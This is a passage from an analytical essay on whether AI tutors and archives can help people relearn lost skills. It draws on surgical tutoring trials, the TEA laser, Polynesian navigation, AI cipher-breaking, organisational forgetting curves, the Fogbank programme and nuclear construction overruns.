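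A later trial of 97 trainees, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, had a similar result when the instructors taught in person. The AI group scored higher when graded by computer and about the same when rated by experts. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with a total of 268 people and found that AI tutoring raised experts' ratings by 0.2 points, a difference too small and uncertain to matter much. They recommend combining AI with human instructors. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review of stomach and bowel surgery, also reports that people learned more when human teachers used AI analysis.

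One reason to keep a human involved is that an AI tutor can improve the skills it is set to teach at the expense of others. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the students from the earlier simulated tumour operations with 14 neurosurgeons. Students taught by AI damaged less healthy tissue than those with no feedback, and came within the surgeons' range. But they also moved their main hand and removed the tumour more slowly, which took them further from the surgeons' standard. The researchers could see this only because they had recordings of skilled surgeons for comparison.

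*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 18 surgeons who could already do the main parts of a keyhole gallbladder removal under supervision. Each did five operations on real patients. After each operation, half of the surgeons spent 30 minutes online with an experienced surgeon who used an AI analysis of a video of the operation, while the others studied alone. At the start, one of the nine coached surgeons properly exposed the structures around the bile duct before cutting, a step that helps prevent serious injury. By the fifth operation, seven did, compared with one of the nine who studied alone. The number of complications did not differ significantly between the groups.

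The coached surgeons had received only four half-hour sessions by then, which made a large difference to one important step. But the human coach may have caused most of that difference, since no group had a coach without the AI. As of 2025, *An artificial intelligence-enhanced coaching mode* described AI coaching for complex operations as largely unexplored.

None of these surgical trials trained beginners to the point where they could operate alone. Simulators also leave out much of the job. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* lists emotional pressure, teamwork and the variation in living tissue as missing. The review also notes that simulators let trainees practise rare emergencies they might never meet during ordinary training, which would be useful for any skill people need only when machines fail.

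### How much time a tutor could save

The time test gives a rough idea of how much these gains matter. Contractor and Reyes's students learned about a quarter more in the same time when they could use AI. If people learn at a steady rate, they would reach the same standard in about four-fifths of the time. The hypothetical hospital laboratory needed 12 weeks to train its technicians to read blood films and 18 weeks in all. With an equally effective AI tutor, the training would take about 9.5 weeks and the whole recovery about 15.5. So the tutor would change the outcome only if the neighbouring hospital could help for between about 15.5 and 18 weeks.

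This extrapolates a long way from a 35-minute session on facts. The saving could be smaller, since progress in most skills slows as people improve. It could also be larger, because those students used a 2025 version of ChatGPT with no special instructions, and some of them used it to avoid the work. Strohmaier and colleagues found bigger effects in longer programmes. But nobody in these trials learned a whole profession, so the trials don't show that AI tutors could halve the time that takes.

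An AI tutor might save more time before the lessons begin. The laboratory's managers spent 4 weeks looking for a retired technician, a set of slides and working microscopes. If a tutor could teach the course, they would not have to wait for the technician, but they would still need the slides and someone who knew which diagnoses were correct.

Most of these trials taught subjects with plenty of such material. GRE questions have agreed answers, former exam writers wrote the tests, and language models have learned from a great deal of text about school mathematics. Eedi's tutor received explanations of why pupils make particular mistakes. The surgical tutor's measures came from comparing experts with novices. The records of a skill that nobody has practised for decades may include none of this, particularly if practitioners relied on tacit knowledge. A blood-film course would be one of the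 easier cases if the hospital had kept old slides with confirmed diagnoses, because the tutor could mark each reading against a known answer.

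## What archives can and cannot teach

The optimistic reply assumes that the knowledge behind a lost skill is on record. While some practitioners remain, learners can ask them about anything the records leave out. Once the last of them has gone, the records have to be enough, whether people read them directly or an AI tutor turns them into lessons. That depends on five conditions:

1. The record survives in a form that somebody can read.
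2. The people who need it can find it.
3. They understand its language, abbreviations and technical terms.
4. It includes every step that they couldn't work out for themselves.
5. They can tell when they have succeeded.

AI has made old records much easier to read and search. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes work on the Herculaneum scrolls, which Vesuvius carbonised in 79 AD and left too fragile to unroll. Researchers now X-ray them and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026, a team in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll. Another project is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. At Notre-Dame in Paris, historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin, which would have taken several decades by hand.

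The Notre-Dame system recognises 88% to 94% of characters. If its errors fall at random, it gets every letter of a five-letter word right 53% to 73% of the time. That accuracy is good enough for historians who want to know who worked at the cathedral and what they built, but it would be dangerous for someone following an old medicine recipe, where one wrong numeral could change the dose.

Even a perfect transcription contains only what somebody wrote down.

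### Why practitioners leave things out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people have knowledge they cannot put into words, which he called tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Practitioners leave out some of what they know because it seems too obvious to mention. The sociologist Harry Collins points out in *The TEA Set* (1974) that pupils learning algebra have to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week. No teacher explains this, and a full list of such rules would never end. *The cultural evolution of technology* similarly argues that a manual of the technology of the central Arctic Inuit would run to hundreds of pages, and that a reader would also need volumes of similar length on natural history, social rules,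 language and beliefs.

Practitioners may also learn a step by feel, as the pulp-mill operators learned to judge pulp by touch. Sometimes they depend on something they have never noticed, and this later delayed the US government when it tried to remake a classified material called Fogbank. Some knowledge belongs to no single practitioner. In a review of Collins's 2010 book on tacit knowledge, Taber explains that Collins came to see one important form of it as held by society as a whole, with individuals drawing on it. If he is right, even a long interview with the last expert would miss part of it.

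### Copying a laser from the journals

In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory got a new kind of gas laser to work, and in 1970 it announced the result. The laser needed electricity to pass evenly through gas at atmospheric pressure, where it usually forms an arc. The laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the current across the laser instead of along it. It called the device the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

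In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The builders who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Of the 12 transfers of knowledge Collins traced, four involved someone working or studying at the other laboratory for a time. Many attempts failed even after a visit, and the builders had to go back or call again. One British group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. They couldn't get it to work or find out why it didn't, and they gave up.

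In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what visitors learned. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how far apart the two should be. The capacitor is heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a long wire to the electrode. A long wire has more inductance, which means it resists sudden changes in current, and too much inductance would keep the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

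The experienced laboratories did not always know what mattered. One laboratory's laser worked partly because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought insignificant. A member of the original Canadian team noticed this only because of his earlier experience. In another case, a laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One group found the machining impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Builders could therefore also learn from one another which instructions they could safely ignore.

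Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. An AI tutor that has only read about a skill is in a similar position, though it may have read far more than any human go-between.

Not all of these failures show that writing has limits, because some scientists held information back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins reported in 1974 that some scientists thought the early articles more misleading than helpful, but in the 2021 interview he recalled very good information in the journals. By 1974 a much fuller article had appeared, with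 scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory trying to build a laser from it first phoned the article's authors, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

Collins also says that he picked a case well suited to his argument. The laser was new, so physicists had not learned the necessary tricks during their training, as they would have in an established field. Experts can fill in much of what an article in their own field leaves out, but people relearning a lost skill would lack the training needed to do the same with its records.

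The problem extends beyond lasers. In the late 20th century, Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how long a piece of it keeps vibrating. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody elsewhere managed to repeat the measurement for about 20 years, despite some years of effort. He stresses personal contact between scientists, but also suggests that a small addition to written reports would make results easier to reproduce.

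### Whether a technology can be uninvented

If people need contact with practitioners to learn a skill, a technology could partly disappear even though its documents survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons, based on the history of how the weapons developed and spread and on what designers remembered of their work. If design stopped and nobody trained new designers, they say, the weapons would become "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy what earlier designers had done. They add that even a ban on testing could lead to some loss of knowledge.

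One objection is that later builders have an easier task than inventors because they know the thing can be built. Other people told the inventors of the TEA laser, in person and in writing, that its principle could not work. The British laboratories could start as soon as they heard that it did. They also had better odds than any inventor, since they could be confident that a solution existed and knew roughly what it looked like.

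That knowledge kept them from giving up too early or following the wrong approach, but it did not include where to put the capacitor, and they still failed when they relied on the articles alone. Skilled teams can sometimes reinvent a device without much help. A French laboratory and a British defence laboratory built a more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians, but both already had experienced staff working on such lasers.

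So the objection is a good reason to expect reinvention to take less time than invention did, but not to expect it to be as quick as retraining. The time test uses a figure for training time, which the managers of a hospital laboratory can estimate if they have a course and someone to teach it. Nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to rediscover an unrecorded step. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence also has a weakness, because designers looking back on their careers may overestimate how much depended on their personal judgement.

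### Finding Tahiti without instruments

Hawaiians stopped sailing to Tahiti around the 14th century, and over time lost the skill of crossing the open ocean without instruments. In the early 1970s a group in Hawaii decided to revive it by building a canoe, *Hōkūle‘a*, and sailing it 2,500 miles to Tahiti. Nainoa Thompson, who joined as a young crew member, describes the effort in *Finding a Way* and *E Ho‘i Mau* (2016). The group had oral traditions and modern research, but no blueprints for the canoe. They did not know how their ancestors had made sails or what food they had taken.

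They also had no navigator. They first approached Tevake, an elderly man from the Santa Cruz Islands whom they believed to be the last deep-sea navigator in Polynesia. He made no promises, and about six months later his family wrote that he had taken his old canoe out to sea alone and never come back.

The group then found Mau Piailug, one of a few remaining master navigators in Micronesia. About 600 people on Satawal, his home island, depended on long fishing trips for food, so navigators there still used the old methods. In 1976 he guided *Hōkūle‘a* to Tahiti in about a month. He had never sailed so far or been south of the equator, where he could not see the North Star he normally relied on.

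Mau went home after a dispute among the crew, and Thompson tried to teach himself. He read books, took university courses and spent hundreds of hours in a planetarium with its lecturer, Will Kyselka. In March 1978 he set out to navigate a second voyage. The heavily loaded canoe capsized in a gale a few hours after leaving, and a crew member, Eddie Aikau, died after going for help on a surfboard. The leaders had set off in stormy weather with a poorly trained crew and no escort boat, so the accident was not a test of Thompson's navigation. But it convinced him that the group didn't know enough and needed a teacher.

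Mau came back in 1979. He had started learning from his grandfather at about age one, but Thompson had started at about 21, so Mau let him take notes and experiment. For two winters they went out every day in Thompson's fishing boat. Thompson found the ocean swells hardest to learn. Mau steered at different angles to the waves so that Thompson could memorise how each angle felt. Mau also taught Thompson to forecast the weather from changes in the clouds over several days, which a single picture of the sky could not show. In 1980 Thompson navigated to Tahiti and back without instruments.

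Mau could not teach Thompson everything. To find Hawaii on the way home, a navigator has to know when the canoe has reached its latitude. Mau judged latitude by the height of the North Star, which is only 7 degrees above the horizon on Satawal. In Hawaii it is at 22 degrees, too high to judge accurately by eye. Thompson eventually realised that at Hawaii's latitude, when the Southern Cross stands upright, the gap between its top and bottom stars is 6 degrees, the same as the gap between the bottom star and the horizon. He ran outside to look, and checked it in the planetarium the next morning.

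Thompson's method therefore combined Micronesian practice, astronomy and his own discoveries. Nobody knows how closely it resembles what Hawaiians did 600 years earlier, but he didn't need to match their methods to reach Tahiti. He could navigate there himself about four years after the first voyage, and the training of others continued for decades. In 2007 Mau inducted Thompson and four other Hawaiians as master navigators, according to MDWiki's *Nainoa Thompson*.

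The recovery also depended on luck. Few navigators remained, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Legacy Continues* notes that Mau had to break with custom to teach an outsider. Thompson describes him as the only one willing and able to do so.

### How the Polar Inuit got the kayak back

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears when European explorers met them in the 1810s, although their ancestors had used all three. According to Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10*, without boats they had to stay on land in summer and live on food they had stored in spring, and without bows they couldn't hunt caribou. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018) report in *Introducing the North Water* that visitors counted 140 people in the whole region in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s. They attribute part of the decline to epidemics and suggest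 that the lack of hunting technology also contributed.

Around that time a party of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, set out on a journey of many years that brought about 16 of them to the Inughuit. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, was fleeing after killing two people, according to *Living in an oasis*. In 1903 a survivor of the journey told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks and hunt from them, shoot with bows and spear salmon. The newcomers adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than theirs.

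Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that the Inughuit remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not recreate them. If so, knowing that these things were possible and badly needing them was not enough. The design of their later kayaks fits this explanation. Around 1900 their boats resembled the large, broad kayaks of Baffin Island, the design their teachers used, rather than the narrow West Greenland kayaks of their ancestors. They took about another half-century to return to the West Greenland design.

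The case is not clear-cut, because the Inughuit may have lacked more than knowledge. Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, describe a long cold period in which the population became isolated and perhaps nearly died out. Wood is scarce in the High Arctic, and ships brought more only later, so a shortage of materials may also have played a part. Researchers also don't know exactly when the kayaks disappeared. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) reports new radiocarbon dates for a kayak found in the region in 1921, which suggest that local people used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. If so, the skill may have vanished within a few generations, which would make the failure to rebuild it more surprising.

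None of these accounts records how long the lessons took. But the Inughuit regained several skills from a handful of people, at least one of whom was still living among them 40 years later, and the Hawaiians needed one willing navigator.

### Why AI could break the old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people used AI to decipher historical documents without a living teacher. The Straits Times reports that they solved dozens of ciphers, including most of those on an online list kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which he found in an online archive. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops. The AI broke the cipher in six hours. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period, and Tomokiyo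 checked the result.

This worked because anyone who knows the language can usually recognise a correct decipherment. Wrong keys nearly always produce nonsense. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s how to estimate the amount of text a codebreaker needs. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. English is so predictable that each additional letter of the message rules out about eight in nine of the wrong keys that remain. After 28 letters, the number of possibilities has shrunk by a factor of

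9²⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶

so usually only one key still gives readable English. Many historical ciphers are more complicated, with separate symbols for common words or names, and need more text. But an AI model can try one key after another, and partial success guides the search, because a few correct letters start to form words.

Very short messages lack this safeguard. Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but the cipher was only two lines long and a reader soon posted a link to a refutation. Schneier also observes that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers on his list to resist for years because they come with less relevant data. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin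 Breen similarly finds that AI does best on historical problems where the data is digitised and people can clearly prove or disprove an answer.

The ciphers are also an odd example of relearning, because the people who solved them recovered messages, not a skill. Church did not learn to solve the next letter without AI. If anything, the skill now looks more vulnerable, since another codebreaker told Tomokiyo that he felt useless. A society that needed people to break ciphers by hand would still have to train them, although they would now have many more solved examples to practise on.

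### Filling the gaps

When a record leaves out a step, an AI model can suggest what it might have been. How much this helps depends mostly on how easily someone can test the suggestion. Suppose a record omits five settings, each with four plausible values. If learners can check each setting separately, they need at most 4 × 5 = 20 trials. If the device fails until all five are right, they may need up to 4⁵ = 1,024 trials. That many trials would take 17 minutes on a computer that runs one a second, but almost 20 years in a workshop that needs a week for each.

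People who built a TEA laser from the articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but did nothing, and they had little idea what was wrong. They could at least tell when they had succeeded, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied early gravitational-wave detectors, and he told Physics Today that scientists disagreed about whether a working detector should be picking up waves. Nobody could therefore use the result to check whether they had built the detector correctly.

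An AI model can often reduce the number of trials with general knowledge. One that handles electronics well would probably suggest a shorter lead to the capacitor, especially now that Collins has written about it. It could also run simulations, much as Thompson used the planetarium. Thompson's solution to the latitude problem is a good example of how to fill a gap, because he worked out an answer from known facts and then checked it against the sky. Without such a check, the AI's suggestion is a guess, even if it is worded as confidently as the documented steps around it. An AI-written manual for a lost skill should therefore mark which steps come from the records and which the AI has supplied.

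Records are most likely to be enough for relearning a skill when people can check the results quickly, cheaply and safely. Such skills include mathematics, programming, translation from well-documented languages and many calculations, provided that learners already have the background needed to understand the records. Crafts such as building a laser or a kayak are harder to relearn this way. The results are clear, but each attempt takes time and materials, so learners may need many months to find a missing step that a practitioner could show them in a minute.

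Records alone are least reliable for teaching skills that people learn by feel and in which mistakes are dangerous or slow to show. A navigator, for instance, might discover an error only after missing the island. But an archive can make this kind of judgement easier to learn if it contains outcomes as well as instructions. A learner with old scans and confirmed diagnoses could check as many decisions in a few weeks as a practising doctor might in years. Recordings of experts at work, like those used for the surgical tutors, can also preserve some physical skill. Somebody has to collect this material while experts still do the job unaided.

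## What it has cost organisations to rebuild a lost capability

The Hawaiians needed one navigator and one crew to reach Tahiti, but building a submarine or a nuclear reactor takes thousands of people in dozens of firms, and they move to other jobs when the work stops. Economists call the resulting loss of know-how organisational forgetting. It is easiest to measure in factories that make the same product many times, because each unit takes more hours of labour after the factory loses experience.

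### What a two-year gap does to a factory

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, treats a manufacturer's experience as a stock, measured in units of output. Every unit the firm makes adds to the stock, and a fixed fraction of the stock disappears each month:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the firm's experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of units it made the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The labour needed for each unit falls as experience grows:

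L(t) = A × E(t)^(−b)

L(t) is the hours of labour per unit, A is the hours a firm would need with a single unit of experience, and b sets how steeply the hours fall as experience grows. Benkard estimated the rates of learning and forgetting from records of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The share of experience kept from one month to the next, δ, was about 0.96, so 61% of the firm's experience was left after a year without production (0.96¹²). Doubling the stock of experience cut the labour per plane by 35% to 40%. A 35% cut means b is about 0.62.

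Suppose a factory makes two planes a month and loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month. Its experience settles at 50 planes' worth, where the monthly loss equals the two planes' worth it gains. Each plane takes 100,000 hours of labour. The factory then makes nothing for 24 months.

experience after the gap = 50 × 0.96²⁴ = 18.8

labour for the next plane = 100,000 × (18.8 / 50)^(−0.62) ≈ 184,000 hours

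Once the factory is making two planes a month again, its experience slowly climbs back towards 50.

| Time since restart | Experience | Hours per plane |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 18.8 | 184,000 |
| 1 year | 30.9 | 135,000 |
| 2 years | 38.3 | 118,000 |
| 3 years | 42.8 | 110,000 |

The 48 planes built in the first two years after the restart would take about 41% more labour than the same number built before the gap. Most of the recovery comes early, but three years after reopening, the factory is still 10% less efficient than it was before the gap.

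The example goes beyond Benkard's figures, because Lockheed never had a two-year halt in production. Even in its worst year it built four planes. A complete halt might do more damage than the equation implies, since a firm building even that few has to keep some of its experienced people.

### Why the L-1011 got harder to build

Lockheed built 250 of the planes between 1970 and 1984. At first the labour needed for each plane fell in the usual way. The 112th plane, finished in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours per plane rose again.

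Benkard checked several other explanations for the second peak in labour per plane. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in late 1977, but output was already very low, and labour per plane did not reach that peak until a plane completed in March 1980. If Lockheed had been paying idle workers to stay, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. A model without forgetting fitted the first 112 planes well but the full set badly, and adding forgetting cut the unexplained variation by more than three-quarters.

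Lockheed could lose skills even if no worker forgot anything, because it laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire the same people when orders recovered. Its union contract made the disruption worse. Senior workers had first claim on vacancies and could displace junior ones during layoffs, so one job opening could set off as many as ten moves. Someone who had worked at Lockheed for 15 years might therefore be new to their current job.

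A manufacturer also loses some of its experience when it changes the product. In 1978 Lockheed began making a shorter version of the plane with fewer doors and a different cargo hold. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other, though the same plants built both. Applying his figure to the hypothetical factory gives a rough idea of how the two losses combine.

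| | Same design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 100,000 hours | 125,000 hours |
| Two-year gap | 184,000 hours | 229,000 hours |

An organisation that restarts after a long gap usually builds a new design too, because the old one is out of date. Outsiders see only the total increase in labour, 129% in this case, and may attribute all of it to lost skill.

### How fast shipyards forgot

Estimates for other industries vary widely. The best-known come from American shipyards that built cargo vessels called Liberty ships at great speed during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the equation for the stock of experience in a 1990 study of those yards. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by the blogger kingcnut, they estimated that the yards lost 15% to 25% of that stock a month, and the economist Peter Thompson later put the loss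 at 3% to 6%.

| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, high | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, low | 15% | 14% | 2% |
| Peter Thompson, high | 6% | 48% | 23% |
| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Peter Thompson, low | 3% | 69% | 48% |

The blog concludes that an idle shipyard would lose half of its knowledge in about a year, which fits only the upper end of Peter Thompson's range of estimates. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson rebuilt the data from original records in the National Archives, which let him account for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and thought the true rate "may well be zero".

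*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) cast doubt on how much the yards had learned. It found that the estimates changed after accounting for investment in equipment, and that the yards had achieved some of their speed by building worse ships. Hours per ship are a poor measure of know-how if a yard can reduce them by buying cranes or skimping on quality.

Other research also suggests slower forgetting than the 1990 study did. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports on a study that found forgetting reduced productivity less than economists had thought. But forgetting does seem to occur in at least some kinds of work. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance companies and their crews, and tried to separate the effect of people leaving from that of people losing their skills. They found forgetting, and fading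 skills accounted for a sizeable part of it.

The highest shipyard figures look too high to use for planning. At a loss of 15% a month, a yard that closed for two years would reopen with almost none of its experience. Benkard's 4% rests on better data, because he had the labour hours for every plane, but it comes from a firm whose contract moved people around unusually often. A manager who wants a figure for a particular factory would do better to look up how its costs changed after past slowdowns.

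All these organisations were still producing when the economists measured them, but the US government once had to restart a process it had shut down completely.

### Fogbank

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for America's nuclear warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. It needed a new supply of a classified material code-named Fogbank, which a plant in Tennessee had made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The production line had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

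The agency recognised the problem at the start and made a sensible plan:

1. Open a new plant in March 2005, to allow two years for relearning the process before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007.
2. Practise in the pilot plant while builders worked on the new one.
3. Develop a substitute that was easier to make, in case the relearning failed.

The agency did not properly carry out any of its three efforts, which were to build a new plant, run a pilot plant and develop a substitute for Fogbank. The construction schedule had no slack, and the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead programme could not settle the argument because he had no authority over the building work. The new plant opened about a year late. The pilot plant ran until 2003, when the agency moved the money to other weapons. Staff resumed work there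 in 2004 and found that certain techniques greatly affected the material's quality, but they did less of this work than planned. The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests, and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had itself warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

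In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches. The agency declared an emergency, called Code Blue, and gave the material priority at its laboratories and factories, but it still missed the September deadline. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008. GAO put the overrun at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems.
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all.
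- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby for a year, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

This figure is an overrun, so it excludes any money the agency had already planned to spend on the new plant and on relearning the process. The largest item paid for keeping people ready at another site, in Texas, so that the delay would not cause skills to be lost there too.

#### Lost expertise or bad management

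The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* presented the affair as support for long-standing fears that ageing weapons scientists would retire and take their knowledge with them. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of one of the weapons laboratories, told the newspaper he did not know how "we forgot how to make fogbank". A spokesman for the agency denied that it had lost crucial skills.

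The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, objected in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. A later post, *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), argued more cautiously that poor planning mattered at least as much as missing staff or old buildings. It also noted that NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008.

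Both sides had a stake in the answer. Several senators wanted more money for weapons factories and their workforce, and lost expertise was a good argument for it. Arms-control groups feared that the same argument would justify new weapons or a return to nuclear testing.

The dates in the audit strongly suggest that the project was late mainly because it started late. The agency expected relearning the process to take two years, and it took about that long, from the opening of the new plant in about spring 2006 to the start of successful production in spring 2008. GAO noted that the plant's delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The agency needed a new plant and two years of trials because knowledge had been lost, but poor management caused the extra year and much of the $69 million.

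The two explanations overlap, however. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing building on the site in 30 years, and GAO thought the lack of recent experience in running such projects had made problems more likely. The people in charge had lost the skill of getting a nuclear factory built as well as the recipe for the material, and even good records would have left out anything the original workers never noticed.

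The Navy had still not received a refurbished warhead in May 2009. The Los Angeles Times reported that deliveries would start late that year, about two years behind schedule. By then the agency had solved the Fogbank problem and was examining a possible fault in another part, so the second year of delay is weak evidence of how long it took to relearn how to make Fogbank.

### Reactors after a long pause

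The United States, France and Britain each built many nuclear power stations, stopped for years, and then tried to build a new type of reactor. All three projects ran far over budget.

The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, are the first that an American company has started and finished in more than 30 years. The US Energy Information Administration reports that they were originally due in 2016 and 2017 at a cost of $14 billion. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was responsible for building them, went bankrupt in 2017. The plant's owners then took charge of the project and hired the engineering firm Bechtel to run the construction.

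France began building Flamanville 3, in Normandy, in 2007, about 16 years after it had last started a reactor. The state-owned electricity company EDF planned to finish it in 2012 but did not connect it to the grid until December 2024. EDF's *2025 Management Report* (2026) records that the reactor has since reached full power. Its design, the European pressurised reactor (EPR), has caused trouble elsewhere too. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *Sizewell C* (2026) that the French and Finnish projects ran more than a decade late and cost four times their original estimates.

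Britain last opened a nuclear station in 1995. When Hinkley Point C in Somerset won approval in 2016, it was expected to cost £18 billion and start generating in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. EDF began building the first of the station's two EPR reactors in December 2018. It now expects that reactor to start in 2030 and the whole project to cost £35 billion in 2015 prices, an overrun of about 94%. Each further year of delay would add £1 billion.

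Construction is only part of the time it takes to recover such a capability. The British government decided to support new nuclear stations in 2008 and concluded its deal for Hinkley Point C eight years later. If the first unit starts in 2030, Britain will have taken 22 years to get from the policy to the electricity, with more than a third of that time spent assembling the money, the builders and the agreements.

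#### Whether the second reactor goes faster

If lost skill caused much of the trouble, the same workforce should do better on its next reactor. Vogtle and Hinkley Point C are a rough test of this, because each has two nearly identical units, with the second about a year or less behind the first.

At Vogtle, Unit 4 took about as long to build as Unit 3 but went through some late stages much faster. Workers poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in March 2013 and for Unit 4 that November. The units entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about ten years and five months after their first concrete. One important set of tests, in which operators heat the reactor's systems to working temperature before loading fuel, took about three months at Unit 3 and about six weeks at Unit 4. Both units had suffered from the same bankruptcy and early mistakes, which probably hid much of the effect of the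 workers' learning on total build time.

Spencer (2026), in *Why building a copy gives Sizewell C an advantage*, reports that construction of the second unit at Hinkley Point C is about 30% more efficient than the first. She works for the company building a near copy of the station at Sizewell, in Suffolk, so she has a reason to present the figure favourably, and she does not define it. If workers get 30% more done in each hour, the same job takes 23% fewer hours. That is close to the 20% reduction for every doubling of output that engineers have long expected in aircraft factories. The second unit may not be finished 23% sooner, however, because workers can still spend months waiting for parts.

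Some of the improvement comes from a change of method. The builders installed four prefabricated concrete rooms in the first unit and 26 in the second, and 195 are planned for Sizewell C. A builder with no experience would also save time by making rooms in a factory, though experience may have taught these builders which rooms they could prefabricate.

EDF reports that the company building the Sizewell C nuclear power station paid Hinkley Point C £1.6 billion for its expertise and for the advantages of being second in a series. About 85% of the design above ground is the same, and many of Hinkley's contractors will move to Sizewell when they finish. The company expects to build the station for £38.2 billion in 2024–25 prices, which the National Audit Office calculates is 22% below the lowest current estimate for Hinkley. That implies a saving of nearly £11 billion, which would far exceed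 the £1.6 billion payment.

But this is a forecast for a station that won't be finished until 2039 at the earliest. In *Sizewell C* (2026), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, says costs are highly likely to rise above that figure. The committee found no comparable nuclear station anywhere that had been finished on time and on budget. The government and investors have agreed to fund Sizewell C up to £47.7 billion, and at that price almost all of the saving would be gone.

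### Submarines and missiles

Britain ordered the first of its Vanguard nuclear-missile submarines in 1986 but did not order its next class, the Astute attack submarines, until 1997. In between, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness cut more than half of its workforce. By 2009 the first three Astutes were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget.

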